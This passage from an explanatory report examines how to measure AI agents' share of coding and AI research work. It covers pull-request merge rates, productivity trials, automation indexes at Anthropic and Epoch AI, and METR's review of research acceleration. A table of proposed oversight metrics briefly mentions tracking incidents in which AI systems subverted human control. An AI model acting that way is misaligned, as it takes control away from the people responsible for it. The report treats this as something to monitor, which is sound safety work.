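| Decision | Share of pull requests that maintainers merge | A merged change may have needed heavy correction |
| Correction | Commits that people add before the merge | Misses corrections that people request and the agent makes |
| Review | Time from opening to decision, number of comments | Includes waiting as well as reading |
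| Afterwards | Share of merged changes that people undo or rewrite | People also rewrite sound code when their plans change |
| Release | Number of versions that users can install | Versions vary greatly in size |

The later stages are closer to what users receive, but their results are harder to credit to an agent. A merge covers one pull request, while a release may combine hundreds of changes by people and agents.

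Rewriting also takes months to show up, and the evidence on it is mixed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), which followed developers at one company for 28 months as AI came to write most of their code, cites some studies that found AI code adds technical debt, meaning shortcuts that make later changes harder. It also cites a controlled experiment that found no added difficulty when other developers later extended code written with AI.

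### Merge rates by agent and task

Much of the research on agents' pull requests uses AIDev, a dataset that Li and colleagues collected from GitHub. It covers five agents and includes reviewers' comments. The curated part has 33,596 pull requests from projects that more than 100 GitHub users have starred (bookmarked). *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) reports that maintainers had merged 71.5% of them, closed 21.6% without merging and left 6.9% open.

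That average mostly reflects OpenAI's Codex, which produced 65% of the pull requests. Without Codex, the merge rate would be 51%. The table combines the rates in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) with those in *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), which examined the 1,293 security-related pull requests.

| Agent | Pull requests | Merged | Merged, security-related only |
|---|---|---|---|
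| OpenAI Codex | 21,799 | 82.6% | 86.6% |
| Cursor | 1,541 | 65.2% | 76.5% |
| Claude Code | 459 | 59.0% | 58.6% |
| Devin | 4,827 | 53.8% | 52.1% |
| GitHub Copilot | 4,970 | 43.0% | 49.6% |

The agents are in the same order in both columns, but this isn't a ranking of ability, because some failed attempts never become pull requests. Copilot's agent works in a draft pull request from the start, so its failures are recorded. When Codex launched in 2025, it let users review the finished change and ask for revisions before opening a pull request. Suppose each agent attempts 100 jobs and does 50 well, and users merge those 50. If every Copilot attempt has a pull request, its merge rate is 50%. If Codex's users discard 40 of the bad attempts before opening a pull request, its merge rate is 50 out of 60, or 83%.

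The speed of the decisions fits this explanation. The median Codex pull request got a decision in under an hour, compared with 9 hours for Devin and 13 for Copilot. Some Codex users were probably merging work they had already checked.

*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) makes a fairer comparison by adjusting for differences between projects and between quarters, and reports a comparatively high merge rate for Claude. But no such adjustment can account for attempts that users threw away.

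Merge rates also vary by the kind of task. Maintainers merged 84% of documentation changes and 79% of changes to the scripts that automatically build and test a project, but only 64% of bug fixes and 55% of changes meant to make a program faster. An overall merge rate therefore depends partly on which tasks people give the AI.

*Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarises two comparisons in which maintainers accepted agents' pull requests less often than human ones. In AIDev, both kinds came from the same popular projects. Watanabe and colleagues compared Claude Code's pull requests with human-written ones by the same developers in the same projects, so the gap isn't just due to who uses agents. But AIDev's pull requests date from 2025, and newer models may have narrowed the gap.

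Rejection doesn't always mean that the code was bad. Ehsani and colleagues read rejected pull requests by hand and found that most had been abandoned by reviewers, duplicated other work, or failed the project's builds or tests. Maintainers also merged larger changes less often. In another analysis, which covered only rejected pull requests with review comments, the main problem was code that didn't work properly. The two results are compatible because pull requests that nobody reviewed have no review comments, so the second analysis left them out. Code that didn't work properly was also often the main problem when maintainers judged benchmark patches for METR.

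### Counting merges that needed no help

A merge shows that a maintainer accepted the final version, whoever produced it. The Base64 fix counts as a merged agent pull request even though reviewers asked for more tests. A person can also add commits to the agent's branch and merge the result. Many projects combine all of a pull request's commits into one, so the main codebase alone may not show who wrote which lines.

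*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) shows how easily a dataset can exclude unaided work. It began with 11,048 decided pull requests from projects with at least 500 stars, of which maintainers had merged 61%. It then removed the 1,249 that had no human comments, because its subject was how reviewers decide. Those 1,249 are the best place to start looking for unaided work. They make up 11% of the total, but that isn't an estimate of the share completed unaided, because maintainers may have rejected some of them or edited them without commenting, and many of the pull requests with comments may have received only a comment of approval.

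A dataset could count unaided merges with a few additions:

1. List every job that someone gave the agent, including attempts that never became pull requests.
2. Mark a job as assisted if a person added commits before the merge. A program can do this because each commit records an author.
3. Find human comments that the agent answered with new commits, and separate requests for changes from approvals and simple questions.
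4. Wait a fixed period, such as 90 days, and mark any merged change that somebody has since undone or repaired.
5. Divide the remaining merges by the number of jobs in the first step.

Suppose people give an agent 100 jobs, which lead to 80 pull requests and 60 merges. People add commits to 15 of the merged changes, and the agent revises another 20 after reviewers ask it to. Of the remaining 25, people revert three within 90 days. The merge rate is 75% (60 of 80 pull requests), but the unaided completion share is 22% (22 of 100 jobs).

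AIDev's review comments make the third step possible at scale. The method works best for agents that do all their work on GitHub. Someone who runs Claude Code on their own computer can correct it ten times before opening a pull request, and finding those corrections would require session logs, which are hard to match to finished code.

### How the gain shrinks on the way to a release

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* is the largest study of the whole path from submitted code to released software. Demirer and colleagues tracked more than 100,000 GitHub developers before and after they adopted an AI tool. They matched each adopter with a developer who never visibly adopted the tool and was similarly active exactly one year earlier, because many people who seem not to use AI today may be using it privately. They identified Copilot users from Microsoft's records and users of other tools from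 public traces, such as the instruction files people write for Claude Code.

Most people who use an asynchronous agent, which works alone and returns a pull request, also use a synchronous one, which works while they watch. To separate their effects, Demirer and colleagues credited commits in agents' pull requests to asynchronous agents and the growth in all other commits to synchronous ones. The table shows the increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, when the first burst of experimenting had passed.

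| Output per developer | Autocomplete | Synchronous agents | Asynchronous agents | Total with all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | 3.9 times |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests opened | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 times |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | Not estimated | 1.3 times |

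The gain gets smaller at nearly every step towards release. Asynchronous agents are an exception at the pull request step, since they open pull requests themselves.

The last column adds up effects on different people, some of whom adopted autocomplete in 2022 and others agents in 2025, so nobody observed a developer whose code output rose 17-fold. The figures are also averages of each developer's percentage change. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average change is 55%, although their combined output has risen by 11%. This matters because synchronous agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active.

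The release estimates cover fewer people because a percentage change requires a starting value above zero. They include only developers who had released something in the 11 weeks before adoption, which was 2,800 of the 17,346 Claude Code users. Their releases rose by 29%, while the estimates for Copilot's synchronous agent and for Codex were about 1% and 0%. The pattern of shrinking gains still held when the researchers analysed developers with different levels of activity separately.

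### The bottleneck argument

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by the human effort that each layer still needs. Somebody has to check the code, combine the changes and decide what to release. If AI multiplies the code but people can do no more of this later work, much of the extra code is of little use. In their model, a gain passes from one layer to the next according to:

*G*₂ = [*θ* × *G*₁^*ρ* + (1 − *θ*)]^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1) ÷ *σ*

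*G*₁ is the factor by which output has grown at one layer, and *G*₂ is the resulting factor at the next. The weight *θ* measures how much the next layer depends on the previous layer's output rather than on human effort. As in Kwa's estimates of uplift, *σ* is the elasticity of substitution, here between that output and human effort.

The researchers fitted *θ* and *σ* to autocomplete because it helps only with writing lines. They got *θ* = 0.75 and *σ* = 0.25, so *ρ* = −3. With 3.28 times as many lines, the formula predicts 1.54 times as many files. Applying it four more times gives 1.09 times as many releases, close to the measured 1.10.

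If the number of lines grew without limit, the same calculation would still give only 1.09 times as many releases. In this model, tripling the code already brings nearly all the benefit extra code alone can bring. Synchronous agents raised releases by 20%, so they must also help with later stages. A version of the model in which these agents only wrote lines predicted about a third of their actual effect on files, commits and pull requests.

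The researchers call the model highly stylised and the values suggestive. The model has two adjustable numbers, fitted to only five measurements. It also holds human effort at the later stages fixed, although people who spend less time typing can spend more time reviewing. Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that Demirer advises companies to make that shift by moving resources towards merging, releasing and maintaining software.

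### Other explanations for the shrinking gain

Some of the drop comes from the units of measurement. AI code is often wordier, which inflates line counts but not release counts. Release counts, however, can understate gains. The .NET team releases a new version every year regardless of how many changes it has merged, so doubling its useful changes would not raise its count of annual releases. Gains could therefore seem to vanish at the release step even where no bottleneck exists.

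Finished issues are a better test, because an issue is a unit of work. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses records from 718 companies to compare those that adopted AI tools early with those that adopted them late or not at all. Coding agents raised lines of code by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. An issue counts as resolved once its code is in live use. The number of resolved issues didn't rise significantly, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. The issues didn't seem to get bigger either, judging by a model that predicted how long each would take an engineer. These effects are smaller than Demirer's partly because they average over everyone at a company, including people who never used the agent.

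Chen and Stratton also found direct signs of a bottleneck at review. After companies adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. The increase in revisions suggests that, besides being short of time, reviewers were receiving work that was less ready to merge. This is the most useful result in either study for measuring delegation, because an agent that submits more pull requests and needs more revisions can be doing more work while finishing a smaller share of it alone.

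The extra software may also be worth less. According to Demirer and colleagues, the number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026, but the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed flat. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79% to 86%. AI may make it easy to publish apps that few people want, or the apps may be as good as before but compete for the same limited attention, in which case the bottleneck is outside software production. The data don't show which explanation is right, and they cover barely a year of agent use.

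People may also adopt a tool just before a busy period, which would make any tool look effective. The researchers checked this with Docker, a non-AI tool for packaging software. Developers who adopted it made 23% more commits in the long run, far below the 109% increase for synchronous agents, so this bias can't explain most of the rise in coding. The bias matters more for releases, where the measured gain is small.

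### METR's randomised trial

A randomised trial avoids that problem, because chance decides who uses AI and when. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR had 16 developers list real issues from projects they had worked on for five years on average. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI for each issue. The 246 issues took about two hours each, including any revisions after review. Because the list was fixed before the coin flip, nobody could look more productive by splitting one job into several pull requests.

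The developers took 19% longer to complete issues with AI. They had expected to take 24% less time, and after the trial they still believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of nearly 40%. The developers also wrote 47% more lines with AI for each hour they had expected an issue to take, so a line count would have shown higher output even though the work took longer.

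The developers' familiarity with their code, the size of the projects, and the AI's unreliability probably all contributed to the slowdown. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. Becker and colleagues warned against applying the result to unfamiliar code or later models. The developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, so the 19% figure now describes older models. The gap between what people believed and what happened is still relevant, because many figures on AI productivity still come from asking people.

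### Why the design stopped working

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports the results and explains why METR didn't trust them. The ten developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, and that these figures underestimate the speedup.

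The trial needed people who would do half their tasks without AI, and fewer and fewer were willing. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruiting harder. Those who did take part were selective about tasks. One avoided submitting issues that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours by hand, and another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

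*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside analysis, examines how much speed-up METR could have missed because some tasks and developers were absent from its data. Assumptions that deliberately favoured AI raised METR's overall estimate from 6% to 20%. Selection on that scale wouldn't hide a doubling of speed, but the adjustment depends on guesses about work the trial never observed.

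Time measurements became unreliable when developers ran several agents at once. Suppose a developer starts three agents on three tasks that would each take an hour by hand, moves between them for an hour and finishes all three. If the developer records an hour for each task, AI appears to have saved no time, though the developer worked three times as fast. Dividing the hour equally gives the right total but may give the wrong time for every task. Some participants told METR that they struggled to report their time for this reason. The first trial could treat the time a task took as the human time spent on it, but the two are no longer the same once people delegate whole tasks.

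METR has since tried other methods. In May 2026 it published a survey about speed and value, which METR (2026) describes as a useful complement to other evidence, though flawed because people find such questions hard to answer accurately. A more promising design gives participants the same task but different AI models. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a script for training a model run faster. Those with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Nobody had to work without AI or choose which tasks to submit, and only active working time counted. But the pilot compared two models on a single task, so it measures progress between models, not how much faster people work with AI than without it.

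## Rating how much of AI research is done by AI

Merge records and timed trials mostly cover work that ends in code. AI research also includes choosing which idea to test, noticing that a training run has gone wrong, and deciding whether a result is worth building on. To include that work, Epoch AI and Anthropic have borrowed a method from labour economics. They list the tasks that make up a job and rate how far AI has taken over each one. The result describes research as a whole, but someone has to choose the tasks, weights and ratings, and each choice can change the result considerably.

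### Epoch AI's task list

Economists who study automation usually start with O\*NET, a US database that describes the tasks in about 1,000 jobs. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) explains why those descriptions are too broad for AI research. The closest job is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", and its first task is to "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software". That task covers almost everything an AI engineer does, so a rating for it would give very little information about which parts AI had taken over.

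In June 2026, Epoch AI published its own list of more than sixty tasks in six categories that follow the stages of a research project. The fourth category, "Run", starts with something like a finished benchmark and its supporting software, and ends with a set of results. It has three parts: monitoring runs, keeping large groups of computers working, and keeping models available to users. The tasks are as specific as watching a training run and catching problems as they appear.

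Epoch AI splits a task into separate tasks if AI would plausibly automate its parts at very different times. The list is especially detailed for decisions that need research taste, such as whether to scale up a particular post-training method, because people disagree about how well AI can make them. Epoch AI considered arranging the tasks by stage of model training instead, but then "writing code for experiments" would have appeared under several stages.

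Each task gets an automation level from 0 to 5:

| Level | Name | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not used | AI adds nothing |
| 1 | Marginal | AI is occasionally handy for looking things up or polishing text |
| 2 | Assists | AI speeds up parts of the task, and a person drives and reviews everything |
| 3 | Collaborates | AI does large chunks under close direction, and a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces |
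| 4 | Leads | AI does most of the task from a general request, and a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result |
| 5 | Autonomous | AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

Suppose a training run starts to go wrong overnight. At level 2, a researcher investigates and has an agent draw charts. At level 3, the researcher tells the agent which batches of data to compare, then decides what to do. At level 4, the researcher asks the agent to fix the run, and the agent finds a bad batch and proposes restarting without it. The researcher corrects the restart point and approves. At level 5, the agent restarts the run and the researcher reads about it in the morning.

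Correcting the restart point is an intervention, so level 4 does not mean that the AI completed the work unaided. Only level 5 is close to that, and it still allows a little human involvement.

Epoch AI's staff assigned the first ratings and describe them as quite subjective. They also point out that a list of what human researchers do may not fit AI researchers well. For example, an AI might never need to write a memo summarising its findings, and future systems might make progress in ways that don't resemble human research.

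### From 15,000 tasks to one percentage

Anthropic applied the scale to its own work three months later, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Most published tests measure what a finished model can do, but this index is meant to show how much of the work of building the next model AI already does. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes the procedure:

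1. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents for July 2026.
2. It grouped them into a tree of 542 nodes, or kinds of work, at different levels of detail. The 378 most detailed nodes contain about 40 sampled tasks each on average.
3. Claude researched how people and AI carry out each kind of work.
4. A separate Claude model read the findings and assigned an automation level.

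By this measure, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was rated "collaborates" or higher, and none of it was fully autonomous.

The company's line shares from around the same time look very different from the 26%, but close to the share at "collaborates" or above:

| Measure at Anthropic | Date | Result |
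|---|---|---|
| Merged lines written by Claude | May 2026 | Over 80% |
| Code contributions written by Claude | September 2026 | Over 90% |
| Research and development at "collaborates" or above | August 2026 | Over 90% |
| Research and development that Claude leads | August 2026 | 26% |
| Research and development that is fully autonomous | August 2026 | None |

The two figures above 90% match partly by coincidence, since one counts code and the other counts all kinds of research work. But the match also makes sense, because at level 3 the AI does large chunks of the work under a person's close direction, and an engineer who works that way can have a line share near 100%. A high line share is therefore good evidence that work has reached level 3, but poor evidence that it has reached level 4.

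Claude does finish some jobs alone, even though the last row is zero. In May, Claude Code succeeded without corrections in 76% of sessions on Anthropic staff's most open-ended tasks. The index rates kinds of work, so if an agent needs no help with seven data-cleaning jobs out of ten and people correct the other three, a rater could reasonably put data cleaning at level 4. Finding the share of tasks completed without help would require checking each of the 15,000 individual tasks for interventions.

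The sample may also over-represent work done by AI, because an agent leaves a written record of nearly everything it does, while a researcher who spends an afternoon thinking about which experiment to drop may leave only one Slack message.

### How weights and splitting change the result

A figure like 26% can change greatly with the weight given to each kind of work. Suppose a small research team did the following in a month:

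| Kind of work | Level | Tasks | Hours by hand for each task | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing evaluation scripts | 4 | 60 | 1 | 60 |
| Finding out why runs failed | 3 | 30 | 4 | 120 |
| Planning experiments | 3 | 8 | 20 | 160 |
| Choosing which method to scale up | 2 | 2 | 30 | 60 |

AI leads one of the four kinds of work (25%), 60 of the 100 tasks (60%), and 60 of the 400 hours (15%). As with merged changes, hours are the best guide to delegation, though they may understate the importance of the work in the last row, because a bad choice of method could waste months of computing.

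The share also depends on how finely the work is divided. If the team counts writing the evaluation scripts and running them as separate kinds of work, both at level 4, AI leads two kinds out of five instead of one out of four. The share rises from 25% to 40% although the work hasn't changed. Epoch AI's rule would prevent this split because AI took over both parts at the same time. Weighting by hours would also prevent the problem, since the 60 hours stay the same however the team divides them.

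A split that follows Epoch AI's rule can also raise AI's share of hours, but that increase is better justified because it reflects delegation that an average rating had hidden. Suppose AI leads in locating the fault, which takes 80 of the 120 hours spent on failed runs, and only assists in deciding whether to continue, which takes the other 40. Listing the two tasks separately, instead of giving them an average rating of 3, raises AI's share from 15% to 35%.

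At level 3, however, a person "stitches things together", and the more finely a list divides the work, the more of that stitching falls between tasks. AI could lead every task on the list while a researcher still carried results from one to the next and noticed when they didn't fit. Unless the list includes this coordination as a task with its own hours, the index will overstate how much of the project AI leads. Anthropic's list has 378 detailed categories, about six times the number of tasks on Epoch AI's list, so percentages from the two wouldn't be comparable even if the ratings were identical.

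### When AI changes the work itself

A commenter on Redwood Research's blog considers the "fraction of work done by AIs" a relatively useless measure because AI changes what work a company does. The records count "Cadillac tasks", which people do only because AI makes them easy, the same way as any other task.

Suppose a team's work in February would take 100 hours by hand, and AI leads none of it. By August, AI leads 10 of those hours. The team has also added charts and checks that would take another 25 hours by hand, and AI leads all of them. AI now leads 35 of the 125 hours on August's list, or 28%, but only 10% of the hours on February's list. Economists measuring inflation have a similar problem because shoppers change what they buy. One common solution is to track the price of a fixed basket of goods. An automation index could likewise include one figure for a fixed list of tasks and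 another for an up-to-date list. Publishing both would keep the measure useful by showing how much of the increase comes from added work.

Anthropic drew its tasks from July 2026, when Claude already wrote most of the company's code. Some of that work may not have existed in February, so additions like the charts and checks could explain part of the rise to 26%.

### Claude as the judge of Claude

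The rating may be the weakest step. *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports guidance from Google that language models used as judges may favour longer answers, give too much weight to formatting, and score responses from related models more highly. Google was describing judges that score a model's output, whereas Anthropic's judge rates an account of who did the work. The risk is probably similar, because one Claude model investigates Claude's role and another rates it. Using a separate model prevents the investigator from grading its own findings, but two versions of Claude could easily be too generous in the same way about what counts as leading.

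Small differences in judgment would matter because so much of the work is rated just below level 4. If over 90% is at level 3 or above and 26% is at level 4, at least 64% is at level 3. A slightly more lenient judge who moved one in ten of those level 3 ratings up would raise the 26% to about 32%, and a stricter one who moved a quarter of the level 4 ratings down would lower it to about 20%. The figure of over 90% is less sensitive to such differences, since less than a tenth of the work is at level 2 or below.

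Lenient judging is less likely to explain the rise since February if Anthropic used the same judge and instructions for both months. But the rise from under 1% to 26% may be less dramatic than it looks, because it only requires about a quarter of the work to have moved up one level, from close direction to supervision.

박정환 (2026) writes in *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개* that verifying the index from outside would require a common method for all companies, and a third party or another company's model to check the judge. If a person needed ten minutes to rate each of the 378 detailed categories from the same evidence, checking the judge would take only 63 hours. Anthropic says it plans to give outside evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, and to have them monitor measures like this one.

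Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes a projection by Benjamin Todd that extends the trend. In it, Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and automation is plausibly almost complete by the end of that year. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better versions of itself.) A straight line through the February and August figures would reach 50% in February 2027 and 100% a year later, but at 100% on level 4, people would still supervise and correct everything. The index has recorded nothing at level 5 so far, so there is no trend from which to predict full automation. The work that AI doesn't yet lead is also likely to be harder to automate than the work it already leads.

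### Google DeepMind's audit

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reached a more modest conclusion about its own research. Decrypt reported that AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The lab found no significant speed-up in its AI progress. Its internal index of model capabilities had risen at a steady rate. Its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the lab attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

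The two companies' percentages measure different things. Google DeepMind's remaining 12% or so is closer than Anthropic's figure to the share of work that AI completes unaided. Most of the work that Claude "leads" at Anthropic would probably fall into Google's 88%, because a person who corrects an agent's course is steering it. But Google's figure leaves out research that produces no code, and it doesn't distinguish between a person who made one suggestion and a person who did half the job.

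In an interview published on 29 November 2026, which The News International reported, Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains. This could be true even though the October audit found no speed-up in the capability index. Progress may get harder as researchers use up the easier ideas, so a lab might need growing help from AI just to keep its old pace. Kavukcuoglu may also have had newer results in mind. Still, a general remark in an interview is weaker evidence than the audit's measurements.

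### Asking the staff

Before it had the index, Anthropic relied partly on a survey of how employees used Claude Opus 4.6. Its February 2026 Risk Report cited the survey in arguing that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from that model, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. In May 2026, METR published a review of this argument and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk.

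METR objected to the sample size, how Anthropic framed the survey, and how coarse the questions were. If a company asks only whether a model could replace a junior researcher, everyone might answer no both when the model can do a tenth of the job and when it can do nine-tenths. The survey would then give no warning until the model could nearly replace someone. More detailed answers, such as ratings from 0 to 5, would show the change much earlier.

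A small sample makes this worse. If all 20 people in a random sample answer no, up to 14% of the staff might still have answered yes if asked (the upper limit with 95% confidence). One wrongly recorded answer would also change the result by five percentage points. Anthropic made this kind of error when its summary counted a missing answer as a no.

The reviewers also thought Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research long before it automated all of it, and that this acceleration could itself add to the risk. They recommended a larger survey with different framing and more detailed answers, along with other evidence that would give earlier warning.

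METR still agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own evaluations and the lack of public reports of Opus 4.6 automating any important field. It would probably have disagreed if it had only the report's evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report also relied heavily on nonpublic evidence, including Anthropic's internal research tests and its monitoring for signs of acceleration.

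Even an accurate survey of productivity would not show how fast a company's AI is improving. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from Redwood Research, disputes Anthropic's estimate of how much faster staff would have to work for progress to double. Anthropic estimated that this would take about ten times the uplift it observed, or roughly 40-fold. Redwood Research guesses about fivefold, and thinks a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, implies about eightfold. Depending on which estimate is right, the same survey answer could mean that progress had barely changed or had nearly doubled.

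### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR later examined the pace of progress more directly. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free for the work.

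METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The estimate draws on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score:

| Estimate of growth since October 2025, compared with the earlier rate | Result |
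|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval for the main analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR suggests two reasons why the figure is lower when all developers are included. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the later growth look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do.

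METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, again with substantial uncertainty. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the earlier rate. A formula that Kwa cites converts this to a researcher uplift of about 2.9, a little above Kwa's central estimate of 2.5 for the spring. The agreement is encouraging because one estimate came from code output and the other mainly from benchmarks and internal evidence, but both are uncertain enough that they could agree by chance.

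In METR's view, as summarised by Globaia, the speed-up came mainly from AI helping researchers. AI was not yet producing major advances entirely by itself in the parts of model training that matter most, though staff saw "signs of life". This fits Anthropic's index, in which over 90% of work is rated "collaborates" or above and none is rated "autonomous". AI can nearly double the speed of research while people remain involved in almost all of it, so a low share of work completed unaided isn't evidence of a slow pace.

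The difference from Google DeepMind's result is harder to interpret. Anthropic's AI may have sped up its research more, but the companies also use different capability indexes, and METR's estimate falls to 1.4 times when it includes all developers' models.

### What the redactions hid

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the report, the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still state its main conclusions about risk, disclose that it had relied on redacted material, and include a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

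The reason is plausible, since details of how a company trains its models would be valuable to competitors. But readers are left with the capability index and have to take much of the rest on trust. Seeing the missing evidence wouldn't immediately settle the question either. METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to combine it.

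Anthropic showed METR measurements from its model training, the compute used in each area, benchmark scores for unreleased models, analyses of how much AI sped up the work, and forecasts for a future model. According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. The redaction leaves a serious gap, because whether research keeps getting faster depends largely on what will limit it next.

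Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. That is much harder to argue when unreleased models are included. Outsiders who rely on public releases could therefore miss an acceleration that is already visible inside a company.

One reason to take the conclusion seriously is that METR's team hadn't expected to find much acceleration. Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

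On the same day, METR published a second review, of Anthropic's August Risk Report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Cotra, who also works at METR, goes further, saying that Anthropic seems to have crossed its safety policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

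### Measures that need no ratings

Automation levels, surveys and capability indexes each leave out a good deal, and *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes tracking several kinds of evidence together. Chan and colleagues published the proposal in March 2026, before either the task list or Anthropic's index. Some of its metrics depend on judgment, but others are ordinary business records:

| What to track | What it could show |
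|---|---|
| Tests of AI on research tasks, and randomised comparisons of people and AI | Whether AI could take over the work |
| Surveys of how much AI helps staff | Whether safety teams gain as much as other teams |
| How researchers spend their time | Which work people have handed over, and how much checking they do |
| Number of researchers, use of compute, and the share of spending that goes to capital instead of labour | Whether computing is replacing people |
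| AI's role in high-stakes decisions, and lists of what AI systems have permission to do | How much authority people have given to AI |
| Later reviews of how well oversight worked | How many AI errors got past the reviewers |
| Incidents in which AI systems subverted human control | Whether AI systems are acting against the people in charge |

Anthropic describes CORE-Bench, a test of the kind in the first row, in which a model must reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the benchmark fifteen months later. A result like this suggests that AI could soon take over such work, and the records of researchers' time could then show whether it did.

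Time records would also help check an index like Anthropic's. If AI leads a quarter of the work, measured in hours, researchers should be spending noticeably less time on that quarter. If their time has shifted from doing the work to correcting it, the index overstates how much they have handed over. Some of their time has probably shifted this way, since The Decoder reports that human code review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic. Chan and colleagues suggest that outside groups could build time-tracking software for companies to use.

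The proposal also covers whether people can keep up with the work they delegate, which automation levels don't measure. Chan and colleagues define the *oversight gap* as the difference between how much oversight research needs and how much it gets. Automation could widen the gap if AI produces more experiments and code than people can review, or if researchers who no longer do the work lose the knowledge they need to spot mistakes. It could also narrow the gap, because agents leave detailed logs, better models make fewer errors, and people who write less code have more time to check it.

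Distinguishing these cases takes more than one measure. If AI's role in important decisions grows while later reviews find few missed errors, the delegation may be justified. If missed errors increase as AI's role grows, the company is probably delegating more than it can supervise.

Anthropic's September publication included two measures besides the automation index, one on the oversight of its agents and one on how it uses compute. According to 박정환's summary, safety research received 6% of the compute that Anthropic used for AI research and development in one week of July 2026, and 12% of the compute used for the AI-led part of that work. This suggests that, measured by compute, AI led a larger share of safety research than of other research. But IT之家 notes that safety research usually needs less compute than training new models, so the 6% doesn't show how much of the staff's effort went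 into safety.

Companies may not want to publish some of these records because they reveal business plans or details about individual employees. For the most sensitive records, Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting, possibly publishing only totals for the whole industry. Outside researchers can start by estimating the number of researchers and the use of compute from public sources.

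## Which unit best tracks delegation and risk

Completed jobs are the most useful thing to count when deciding what to delegate, provided the count comes with a record of the time people spent on them. Assessing risk requires more than one measure. An AI that carries out a whole cyberattack is dangerous because it finishes the job, but an agent can do damage with one bad action in a job it never finishes. AI can also speed up AI research while people still take part in nearly all of it.

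### When handing over a job saves time

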